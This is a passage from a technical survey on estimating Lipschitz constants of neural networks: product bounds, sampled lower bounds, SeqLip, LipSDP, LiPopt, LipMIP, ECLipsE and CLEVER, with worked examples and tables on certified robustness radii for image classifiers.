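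They also tried the largest ratio of output change to input change over pairs of training inputs, which is a weaker lower bound. In one small network after 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data), this bound was 8.84, while the bound from the Jacobians was 19.39. The ratio for two separate inputs averages the slope along the line between them, so it misses short steep stretches.

They compared both bounds with a close estimate of the true Lipschitz constant on a toy problem. They drew 45 points in a plane from three overlapping classes and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified every point correctly. The largest Jacobian norm at the 45 points was 135.8, about 6% below the maximum of 144.2 on a grid of a million points over the surrounding square. A square four times as large also gave 144.2. The product bound was 389.1, or 2.7 times the grid estimate.

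The steepest slopes lay along the decision boundary, and Khromov and Singh suggest this is why the lower bound was so tight. The overlap between the classes also helped, because it forced the boundary to pass close to many of the training points.

Khromov and Singh also trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small dataset of digit-like signals with 40 numbers each. They added 1,000 test signals and a million weighted averages of pairs to the 4,000 training signals. The largest Jacobian norm in this bigger set was much closer to the original lower bound than to the product of layer norms.

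For ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, the product bound was around 10^27 before training, which is what fifty factors of 3.5 would give. The gap between the product and the sampled lower bound reached about 40 orders of magnitude. If the sampled value were a valid upper bound, a certified radius based on the product would be smaller than one based on the sampled value by the same factor.

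Each Jacobian of this network has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and computing the lower bound over all 1.2 million training images would have taken almost as much computation as training the network. Khromov and Singh therefore used 200,000 images. To estimate the error this introduced, they computed the Jacobian norms of ResNet18, a smaller related network, on the full training set. The maximum over random subsets of 200,000 images was about 10.5% too low on average, and the maximum over subsets of 50,000 was about 21% too low.

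They also looked for inputs where ResNet18 is steeper. They took the 1,000 training images with the largest Jacobian norms, averaged them in pairs and measured the norms at these "hard" averages. The distribution of norms shifted upwards, but by less than a factor of two. For six CIFAR-10 networks, they used a PGD attack to move the training images by a distance of up to 0.5. The largest Jacobian norm rose in three of the networks, by at most 4.5%, and fell in the other three.

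Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound is close to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the largest slope on and around the data distribution. The dense grid supports this directly for the toy problem. The evidence for ImageNet networks is weaker, because averaging images is not a search for steep slopes. The PGD attack on the CIFAR-10 networks was not such a search either, since PGD looks for points of high loss.

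### Growth during training

During training, the sampled lower bound for the MNIST1D network with 256 hidden units grew 63-fold and the product grew 66-fold, so the ratio between them hardly changed. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the product only 10-fold. The product must therefore have started at least four times as large as the sampled lower bound, or the lower bound would have ended up above the upper bound. This agrees with Geuchen and colleagues' result that the product greatly overestimates the Lipschitz constant of wide random networks, though training evidently removed part of the excess.

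Khromov and Singh derived an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant that rises in proportion to the number of training steps if the gradients stay bounded. The observed growth was slower. Late in the training of the 256-unit network, doubling the number of epochs multiplied the product by about 1.5 and the lower bound by about 1.4. Networks trained with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss showed the rise too. Why layer norms grow is a separate question that involves the loss, the optimiser and weight decay.

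An overestimate by a constant factor would still allow comparisons between networks or between stages of training. In some experiments, the two bounds moved together. When Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, both bounds rose until the networks had about as many parameters as training images, then fell as width increased further. The test loss followed the same pattern.

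The trends that Khromov and Singh fitted to the last third of ResNet50's training imply that the product grew about 19-fold between epochs 60 and 90, while the sampled value grew by about 20%. The ratio of the product to the sampled value also grows with depth. In fully connected networks with layers of 64 units, their fitted trends imply that going from two to five hidden layers multiplies the product by about 21 and the sampled value by about 6 after training. Before training, the product rises by about a third over the same range, and the sampled value falls to a tenth.

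In another experiment, Khromov and Singh deliberately changed the sampled slope by adding the largest sampled Jacobian norm to the training loss as a penalty. The test loss improved, but the product bound barely changed. A change in the product is therefore poor evidence of a change in sensitivity near the data, especially in deep networks.

### Smaller networks and weaker samples

Gaps of a few hundredfold or less are common in small networks, but they depend heavily on the choice of lower bound. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (Bose, 2022) compares the product bound with the largest ratio between pairs of test images, the weaker of the two lower bounds above. Bose reports two sets of measurements for fully connected networks on MNIST and two for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The MNIST measurements include a tighter upper bound, which required too much computation for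 the convolutional networks.

| Network and dataset | Product bound | Tighter upper bound | Largest ratio between image pairs | Product divided by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, first set | 2,041.6 | 800.5 | 18.91 | 108 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, second set | 997.5 | 406.7 | 27.93 | 36 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, first set | 733.2 | not computed | 2.25 | 326 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, second set | 727.1 | not computed | 19.28 | 38 |

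The largest ratio is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but Bose treats it as the actual constant and concludes that even the tighter bounds are 20 to 50 times too high. The two CIFAR-10 products are nearly equal, so almost all of the difference between 326 and 38 comes from the sampled ratios, which depend on how many pairs the search covers. In Bose's CIFAR-10 tests, the largest ratio within a batch averaged 7.1 for batches of 50 images and 17.9 for batches of 2,000.

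In both MNIST cases, the product was at least 2.4 times too high, because another valid upper bound was that much lower. The remaining factors of 42 and 15 could arise because the tighter bound is also too high, because the image pairs missed steep places, or both.

### What sampling can miss

The same uncertainty applies to sampled Jacobians. A ReLU network is linear within each region where the pattern of active units stays the same, so one Jacobian describes one region exactly and gives no information about the others. Zhou and Schoellig review earlier work showing that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, while a million samples can visit at most a million of them. The dense grid worked in the toy problem because the input had only two dimensions. With the 40 dimensions of MNIST1D, a grid with two points along each axis would have about a trillion points.

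An undetected steep region can be simple to build. Let u be the brightness of one pixel minus some fixed value, and add

2000 · [ReLU(u) − 2 · ReLU(u − 0.0005) + ReLU(u − 0.001)]

to one logit. This adds a spike of height 1 and slope 2,000 that occupies a strip only 0.001 wide and is zero everywhere else. Pixels in ordinary 8-bit images take values 1/255 apart, or about 0.004. The strip therefore fits between two neighbouring brightness levels, and even between a level and the midpoint to the next. No such image falls inside it, and neither does the average of any two. All the Jacobians at images and at their pairwise averages would stay exactly as they were, while the true constant rose to around 2,000 or more.

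An attacker who can set pixels to any real value could reach the spike by slightly changing a single pixel, and the prediction would change wherever the logit margin was below 1. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such a spike, and Khromov and Singh found no sign of one. But for this network, a radius computed from the sampled constant would be wrong, while the radius from the product bound, however small, would still be valid.

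## Algorithms that compute tighter upper bounds

The product bound is always valid but usually too high to be useful. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so no known algorithm can always compute it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

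Scaman and Virmaux's proof that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard uses a network that adds up the outputs of its ReLUs. The gradient at an input is the sum of the weight vectors of the active units, so finding the Lipschitz constant means finding the group of units that can be active together and whose weight vectors have the longest sum. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, any group can be the set of active units at some input, which leaves 2^n candidates for n units. Scaman and Virmaux rewrote a known NP-hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, in this form.

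Approximating the Lipschitz constant can be hard too. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) studied this problem for perturbations measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. They showed that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Both results concern the worst case, so an algorithm may still do well on particular networks.

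### SeqLip and the alignment of layers

Scaman and Virmaux's own method, SeqLip, replaces the slope of each ReLU with a variable between 0 and 1 and allows every combination of values, including those that no input produces. The diagonal matrix D_i holds the variables for layer i. The largest norm of W_m · D_{m−1} · … · D_1 · W_1 over all combinations is a valid upper bound, but a deep network has too many combinations to search.

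SeqLip therefore handles one layer of ReLUs at a time. The singular value decomposition writes each weight matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. SeqLip splits each middle layer's stretch into two equal factors, each its square root, and groups one with the ReLUs before the layer and the other with the ReLUs after it. For each layer of ReLUs, it finds the switches that maximize the combined block's norm, then multiplies these maxima together.

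For the earlier example of diag(10, 0.1) followed by diag(0.1, 10), SeqLip gives the true constant, 1, while the product bound is 100. It is also exact for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, it gives 2 instead of 1 because it allows both units to be active at once.

The possible gain over the product bound grows with depth. If one singular value dominates in every layer and the dominant directions are random, each layer of ReLUs reduces the bound by a factor of about π, so a network with five weight matrices and four ReLU layers between them gains a factor of nearly 100. SeqLip's gains on trained networks were smaller. On convolutional networks for MNIST, it lowered the product bound by a factor of 2 with 4 layers and 5.4 with 10. On AlexNet, with different weights from those Szegedy and colleagues used, it lowered the bound from 36.2 million to 5.45 million.

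These figures for image networks are estimates and cannot support a certificate. With 20 ReLUs in a layer, a computer can try all roughly one million on-off settings. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux used gradient ascent, which can miss the maximum, and kept only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix. In *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) object to SeqLip because it does not guarantee an upper bound.

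### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, treat all the layers in one optimisation problem. Suppose the input to a ReLU changes by u and its output changes by a. A line between two points on the ReLU's graph has a slope between 0 and 1, so a lies between 0 and u. A single quadratic inequality expresses this:

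a(u − a) ≥ 0.

For an activation function with slopes between α and β, the inequality is (a − αu)(βu − a) ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues use slopes from 0 to 1 for the sigmoid, but Luo and colleagues show that its slope never exceeds 1/4, so the inequality could be made stricter by setting β to 1/4.

The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how such inequalities give a Lipschitz bound. If x changes by d, the inputs to the two units change by d and −d. Let a and b be the changes in their outputs. Then a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0, and multiplying out confirms that

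d² − (a + b)² = 2·a(d − a) + 2·b(−d − b) + (d − a + b)².

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the output change a + b is never larger than d in absolute value. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, and this bound is exact.

The difficulty is finding the right multipliers, which are both 2 here. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ for which some non-negative numbers λ_i satisfy

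ρ‖d‖² − ‖W_2 a‖² − 2·Σ_i λ_i a_i(u_i − a_i) ≥ 0 for all vectors d and a, where u = W_1 d.

The sum is never negative for changes the network can produce, so ‖W_2 a‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The left-hand side is a quadratic form in d and a, so the condition requires its matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix depends linearly on ρ and the λ_i, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem for which standard solvers can find the global minimum. A deeper network adds the same kind of inequality for every ReLU in every layer. As Syed and Hu point out, one choice of multipliers reproduces the product bound, so the best choice gives a bound at least as tight.

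### The variants of LipSDP and a correction

LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer, and LipSDP-Neuron has one per neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons and which they described as the most accurate version. Its proof needs a correction. It assumes that the differences between two neurons' changes obey the same rule as the changes themselves:

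(a_1 − a_2)·((u_1 − u_2) − (a_1 − a_2)) ≥ 0.

Suppose the inputs to two ReLUs both rise by 1, but the first unit is active and the second is far below zero. Then u_1 = u_2 = 1, a_1 = 1 and a_2 = 0, and the left-hand side is −1. Pauli, Koch and colleagues reported a counterexample to the resulting theorem in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). Later work, such as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), states the theorem without the pair terms. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer never used these terms, so their bounds remain valid.

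Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that their bounds for MNIST networks were very close to the true constants, because the bounds were close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices. For ReLU networks, that norm can exceed the true constant, as in the earlier example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so being close to it does not show that the bounds are tight.

Running time rises steeply with width. On a 9-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5.2 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000, about 141 times as long for six times the width. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues bounded groups of five layers separately and multiplied the bounds. This took 708 seconds for 500 layers of 100 units, but the multiplication between groups makes the overall bound looser.

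In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) divided the problem without this loss. They used the pattern of zeros in LipSDP's large matrix to replace the single constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends LipSDP to activation functions that act on groups of neurons.

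### Polynomial optimisation

LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean perturbations. Multiplying that bound by the square root of the number of input dimensions (√784 = 28 for MNIST) gives a bound for ℓ∞ perturbations. LiPopt, a method by Latorre and colleagues, bounds the ℓ∞ constant directly.

The relevant slope, the gradient's ℓ1 norm, is the largest value of ⟨t, gradient⟩ over vectors t with entries between −1 and 1. If switches s_i between 0 and 1 replace the slopes of the activation functions, this expression is a polynomial in t and the switches. A number λ is an upper bound if λ minus the polynomial is never negative. LiPopt proves this by writing the difference as a sum of products of factors that cannot be negative, such as s_i and 1 − s_i, with non-negative weights. With t = 1, the polynomial for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is s_1 − s_2, and the identity

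1 − (s_1 − s_2) = (1 − s_1) + s_2

proves that 1 is an upper bound. A linear programme finds the weights and the smallest λ.

Using products with more factors tightens the bound, but the number of products grows quickly. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units has about 1.5 million products of up to two factors and 930 million of up to three. Latorre and colleagues reduce the number by leaving out combinations of neurons that the network does not connect. They tested LiPopt on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, from which 95% of the weights had been removed without losing test accuracy. For the logit of the digit 8, the product bound was 691.5 and LiPopt's bound was 88.3. The largest sampled slope was 84.2, so LiPopt's bound was at most 5% too high.

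The theory behind LiPopt requires differentiable activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. The method can also run out of memory, as a version with up to three factors did in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) on a fully connected network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units.

### Exact local constants

Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP computes the exact local Lipschitz constant of one output over a bounded region, for ℓ1 or ℓ∞ perturbations. It gives every ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and uses linear inequalities to link it to the sign of the ReLU's input. This excludes combinations of active units that no input in the region produces, such as both units of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Further inequalities reproduce the backward pass that computes the gradient, and a mixed-integer programming solver then maximises the gradient's dual norm. The search can take exponential time, but stopping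 it early still gives a valid upper bound. Letting the variables take fractional values gives LipLP, a bound that is faster to compute.

Exact computation also requires care with the ReLU's derivative at zero. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, but PyTorch sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0, so it computes a derivative of 2 there instead of 1. Jordan and Dimakis proved that the chain rule is reliable for all ReLU networks except those whose weights lie in a set of measure zero.

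LipMIP computes the local Lipschitz constant exactly, so its results can be used to measure the errors of other methods. One test used networks with three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to distinguish MNIST 1s from 7s, and considered inputs within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 from a given point. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average. LipLP's estimate was 39% too high, LipSDP's 114% and the product bound 213%, while the largest slope in a random sample was 42% too low. The comparison puts LipSDP at a disadvantage because LipSDP bounds a global Euclidean constant, not a local one.

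On networks with ten inputs, over the whole unit cube, LipSDP's bound was 39% too high and LipLP's was 362% too high. A likely reason is that LipLP, unlike LipSDP, benefits when ReLUs cannot switch. Many cannot switch within a small region, but far more of them can within the cube.

Other local methods come with ways to tell whether their bounds are exact. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) provides a test for a bound computed by semidefinite programming. The semidefinite programmes are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the method first constructs a smaller network that computes the same function near the chosen input. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) derives lower and upper bounds and gives conditions under which these bounds equal the exact constant.

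### Bounds computed one layer at a time

*ECLipsE* (2024) replaces LipSDP's large problem with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. It reports much faster computation than earlier methods, with comparable bounds. A simpler version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs only a formula for each layer.

The product bound carries a single number from one layer to the next, which amounts to enclosing all possible changes in a ball. ECLipsE-Fast encloses them in an ellipsoid, which can be narrower in some directions. If the network's input moves by at most 1, the changes a in the outputs of layer k satisfy aᵀP_{k+1}a ≤ 1, where P_1 is the identity matrix and

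P_{k+1} = 2λ_k I − λ_k² W_k P_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ, with λ_k = c/‖W_k P_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ‖ and c = 1.

The Lipschitz bound is the square root of ‖W P⁻¹ Wᵀ‖, where W is the last weight matrix and P is the last of these matrices.

For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the product bound encloses the possible changes in the two hidden units, for a unit change in x, in a circle of radius √2. ECLipsE-Fast uses an ellipse that also extends √2 in the direction where the units change oppositely, but only 1 in the direction where they change together. The output depends only on the change in the direction where they change together, which it multiplies by √2. The resulting bound is therefore √2, between the product bound of 2 and LipSDP's exact value of 1.

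Syed and Hu proved that any c between 0 and 2 gives a valid bound. In this example, c = 1.9 lowers the bound to 1.03. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), however, the best choice is c = 1, which gives a bound of 2, while c = 1.9 gives 4.6. The best value depends on the weights that follow, which ECLipsE-Fast does not use when it sets λ_k. Syed and Hu also derived formulas that use row sums instead of spectral norms. Because all these bounds are valid, a user can compute several and keep the smallest. In their experiments, this consistently improved on ECLipsE-Fast.

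*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adapts the approach to local constants by giving each neuron its own range of slopes. For example, a ReLU whose input stays positive throughout a region has a slope of exactly 1 there. As the region shrinks, the bound approaches the Jacobian norm.

### The size of network these methods can handle

The table gives the published figures. Each lower bound is the largest slope that a sample or search found, and each running time is for the tighter bound. The rows use different norms and regions, so only figures within a row are comparable.

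| Network | Product bound | Tighter bound | Lower bound | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 20 units each, two inputs (Scaman and Virmaux) | 33.0 | 21.5 (SeqLip) | 6.56 | not reported |
| 10 layers, 20 units each, two inputs (Scaman and Virmaux) | 19,248 | 2,463 (SeqLip) | 17.1 | not reported |
| Convolutional, 10 layers, MNIST (Scaman and Virmaux) | 4.5 million | 820,000 (SeqLip, not guaranteed) | 107.8 | not reported |
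| AlexNet (Scaman and Virmaux) | 36.2 million | 5.45 million (SeqLip, not guaranteed) | not reported | not reported |
| Hidden layers of 300 and 100, pruned, MNIST (Latorre and colleagues) | 691.5 | 88.3 (LiPopt) | 84.2 | not reported |
| Three hidden layers of 20, MNIST 1s and 7s (Jordan and Dimakis) | 3.13 × exact | 1.39 × exact (LipLP) | 0.58 × exact | 0.23 s |
| Hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20, ten inputs (Jordan and Dimakis) | 10.97 × exact | 1.39 × exact (LipSDP) | 0.67 × exact | 2.7 s |
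| One hidden layer of 3,000 (Fazlyab and colleagues) | no number given | no number given (LipSDP-Neuron) | no number given | 735 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 (Fazlyab and colleagues) | no number given | no number given (LipSDP-Neuron, split) | no number given | 708 s |

Exact computation took about a minute for networks with 60 or 70 ReLUs, and LipSDP took minutes for networks with a few thousand. ECLipsE-Fast and Syed and Hu's formulas can handle much larger networks because the number of matrix norms they require grows only in proportion to depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth.

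Convolutional networks are harder to bound. *ECLipsE* suggests writing each convolution as an ordinary matrix, but such a matrix can have billions of entries. The paper leaves methods designed for convolutional and residual networks to future work.

### Why the certified radii stay small

Even a nearly exact global bound certifies only a small radius for an ordinarily trained network. Suppose the logit for the digit 8 in Latorre and colleagues' network exceeds another logit by 10, and both have the same Lipschitz constant. The product bound certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 10/(2 × 691.5), or about 0.007, and LiPopt raises this to 0.057. Since the constant is at least 84.2, even its exact value would certify a radius of at most 0.059.

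A better algorithm could tighten the bound far more for Scaman and Virmaux's 10-layer MNIST network, but the outcome is similar. They found a slope of 107.8, so no valid global Lipschitz constant can be lower. With a logit margin of 10, a global constant can therefore certify a Euclidean radius of at most 10/(√2 × 107.8), or 0.066. By comparison, adding 0.1 to every pixel is a perturbation of length 2.8.

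The true constant is itself large in these networks because ordinary training does not limit the steepest slope. Two remedies are to limit the slope during training and to use a local bound, which only has to hold near a given input. In random networks, Latorre and colleagues found local bounds clearly below the global one. But certifying a larger radius requires a bound over a larger region, where more ReLUs can switch on or off, and the bound rises.

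## Measuring sensitivity near data points

For networks too large for verified bounds, researchers measure slopes and distances around individual inputs. These measurements take fairly little compute and describe the part of the input space where images lie, but most of them can make a network look safer than it is.

### A flat stretch next to the boundary

A network with one input and two classes is enough to show how far such measurements can disagree. Let the lead of the predicted class over the other class be

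g(x) = 1.002 − 0.1x − 99.9 · ReLU(x − 0.02) + 99.9 · ReLU(x − 0.04).

At x = 0 the lead is 1.002 and falls at a rate of 0.1. Between x = 0.02 and x = 0.04 it falls at a rate of 100, reaching zero at x = 0.03, so the input margin at x = 0 is 0.03. Dividing the lead by the slope at x = 0 would put the boundary at a distance of 10.02, more than 300 times the true distance.

A finite difference divides the change in output between two points by the distance between them. It is 0.1 between 0 and 0.01, and about 40 between 0 and 0.05. Both are average slopes, so neither reaches the steepest slope, 100.

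Random sampling can find the steepest slope. The steep stretch fills a fifth of the interval within 0.05 of x = 0, so ten random points miss it about 11% of the time, and a single point inside it gives the exact local constant, 100. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem then guarantees a radius of 1.002/100, or about 0.01. The theorem guarantees a larger radius, 0.02, when applied to a ball of that radius, because the slope inside that ball never exceeds 0.1.

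An optimiser could also climb towards steeper points, as Luo and colleagues do to estimate the largest gradient norm of twice-differentiable functions. This doesn't work well for ReLU networks because their gradient is constant within each linear region. At x = 0, for example, the slope is 0.1 on both sides, so the optimiser has no direction to climb in.

### Minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack looks for the nearest input with a different prediction. DeepFool, as Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) describe it in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, repeatedly replaces the decision boundary with a linear approximation. For a Euclidean perturbation and a single rival class, each step is

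δ = −g(x) · ∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖₂²,

which is the shortest move that would bring the lead to zero if the slope stayed the same. In the example, DeepFool jumps straight to x = 10.02, where the prediction has indeed changed. The distance of 10.02 is a valid upper bound on the input margin, but a very poor one. Fifteen halvings of the interval between 0 and 10.02 would locate the boundary to within about 0.0003. With thousands of inputs, halving finds the boundary only along the line the attack happened to take, and a closer boundary may lie in another direction. FAB, a later attack, also linearises the boundary, but it pulls each step back towards the original image to keep the perturbation short.

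An attack distance also gives a lower bound on slope. If the prediction changes at distance d from x, the original class's lead over the new class has fallen by at least M(x), so the slope of that lead must be at least M(x)/d in magnitude somewhere along the line between the two points. This bound comes from a finite difference in a direction chosen to change the prediction.

The following table compares the measurements, assuming exact arithmetic. Its last column gives the results for the example, where the local constant within 0.05 is 100 and the input margin is 0.03.

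| Measurement | Local Lipschitz constant of the lead | Input margin | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at the input | never too high | lead divided by gradient norm can be too large or too small | slope 0.1, distance 10.02 |
| Finite difference | never too high | no bound unless the prediction changes | slope 0.1 or 40, depending on the step |
| Largest gradient sampled within 0.05 | never too high | resulting radius can be too large | radius 0.05 if sampling misses the steep stretch, 0.01 if not |
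| Minimum-norm attack | gives a lower bound, M(x)/d | never too small | distance 10.02, or 0.03 after halving |
| Verified local bound | never too low | resulting radius is never too large | radius 0.01 to 0.02, depending on the ball |

Croce and Hein retested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes FAB, and gave a clearer picture of how much attacks overestimate robustness in practice. According to Khan and colleagues, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defence. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

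### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues wanted a robustness score that did not depend on any attack and could be computed for ImageNet networks. Their method, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), estimates the local constant in Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem from a sample of gradients. For an image x, its predicted class c and a target class j, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around x.
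2. At each point, compute the gradient of the lead F_c − F_j by backpropagation and take its dual norm. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 values.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−((a − y)/b)^c′) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards, so a is the largest value the distribution allows.
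5. Divide the lead at x by the fitted a. The score is this ratio or the ball's radius, whichever is smaller.

For an untargeted score, the method repeats these steps for every other class and takes the smallest result.

The fitted endpoint a is meant to correct for steep points that sampling missed. Weng and colleagues justify the choice of distribution with a theorem about the maxima of independent samples. If the maxima, suitably rescaled, converge to a limiting distribution as the batches grow, that distribution must belong to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. Their statistical tests did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution for 93% to 100% of images, depending on the network and target.

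However, the theorem does not strictly cover ReLU networks. Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the gradient norm can take only finitely many values. The largest value then has a positive probability, so in large enough batches almost every maximum equals it, and the maxima have no smooth limiting distribution. The reverse Weibull curve is at best an approximation for smaller batches. A good fit to the observed maxima is also weak evidence about any steep region that none of the samples entered.

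The geometry of the ball makes this more likely, because in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. For MNIST images, half of the points drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius 5 are more than 4.995 from the centre. CLEVER therefore takes almost no samples between an image and the decision boundary, which is usually less than 3 away.

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack. The table gives average ℓ2 values for a random target class and for the runner-up class, which is the most probable class after the true one.

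| Network | Attack, random target | CLEVER, random target | Attack, runner-up | CLEVER, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.833 | 1.432 | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLUs | 1.923 | 2.565 | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
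| CIFAR-10, convolutional and distilled | 0.624 | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

In most rows the score is below the attack distance, as an estimated lower bound should be. Defensive distillation roughly doubles the score on CIFAR-10, and the attack distance rises by a similar factor. Larger logits alone would not raise the score, because it depends on a ratio.

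For three of the networks, the average score exceeded the average attack distance, so for some images the score must have been larger than the distance to a known adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, with one hidden layer and the runner-up class as the target, the average score was more than twice the attack distance. On ImageNet, the score exceeded the ℓ2 attack distance for at most 4% of images with MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for 15% to 25% with Inception-v3, depending on the target. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small.

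A score far below the attack distance may mean that a stronger attack exists. But even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a radius smaller than the distance to the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, the radius is 0.01 and the boundary is at 0.03.

Weng and colleagues also tested an older method that fits the same kind of distribution to slopes between pairs of random points. For the convolutional MNIST network and a random target, it gave an average radius of 9.6, nearly five times the attack distance, probably because random pairs rarely line up with the steepest direction. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 1/√d along any given direction, or 1/28 for an MNIST image, whereas a gradient gives the slope in every direction at once.

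In *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022) tested random search on networks whose Lipschitz constant they knew to be exactly 1. They aligned the direction that each layer stretches most with that of the next layer, and kept the coordinates of these directions non-negative so that the ReLUs would not change them. The gap between the random search estimate and 1 depended on the number of input dimensions.

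### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) argued that CLEVER shares a weakness with the attacks it was meant to replace. The argument applies to any vulnerable network once a preprocessing step, h(x) = ceil(255x)/255, rounds each input up to the nearest multiple of 1/255. Ordinary 8-bit images already have such values, so their predictions stay the same, and all adversarial examples stored as 8-bit images still work. But h is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost surely lands on a flat step. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and the CLEVER score wrongly indicates that the network is highly robust.

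CLEVER's theory does not apply to functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The resulting function is Lipschitz continuous, but as the ramps get narrower, the chance that a sample lands on one approaches zero.

For images, the ramps would have to be extremely narrow. In Goodfellow's illustration, they are a fifth as wide as the steps. In 784-pixel images, nearly every sample would have some pixels on such ramps, where the slope is five times that of the original network. For all 512,000 samples to miss the ramps, the ramps would have to take up well under one part in 400 million of each step. For most pixel values, 32-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish a ramp that narrow from a jump.

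Goodfellow also argues that this kind of rounding keeps CLEVER's conditions from ever holding exactly, because any function that is not constant changes in small jumps on a computer. The gradients of saturated units can also round to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed. Goodfellow adds that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its score does not guarantee robustness.

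Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is meant for people who know how their network works. It uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it, and it samples many points, so it can still find useful gradients when those in a small region are useless. For a known rounding step, they propose applying the step when computing the output but treating it as the identity function when computing the gradient. This gives nearly the same gradients as removing the rounding.

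The test used 100 images and DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet network. Neither reducing the images from 8 to 3 bits per colour channel nor applying JPEG compression made the network look more robust. For random targets, the average score was 0.356 without any transformation, 0.262 with the reduced bit depth and 0.278 after JPEG compression.

The reply handles flat steps that the user knows about, but steep regions can also arise within the network's own layers, where there is no separate function to replace. One example is the narrow spike described earlier, which fits between two brightness levels. The reply also does not make the estimate a guaranteed lower bound, and in the Inception-v3 results it was not a lower bound for some images. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) still introduces CLEVER in a passage on tighter upper bounds for the local constant,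 although the fitted endpoint is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

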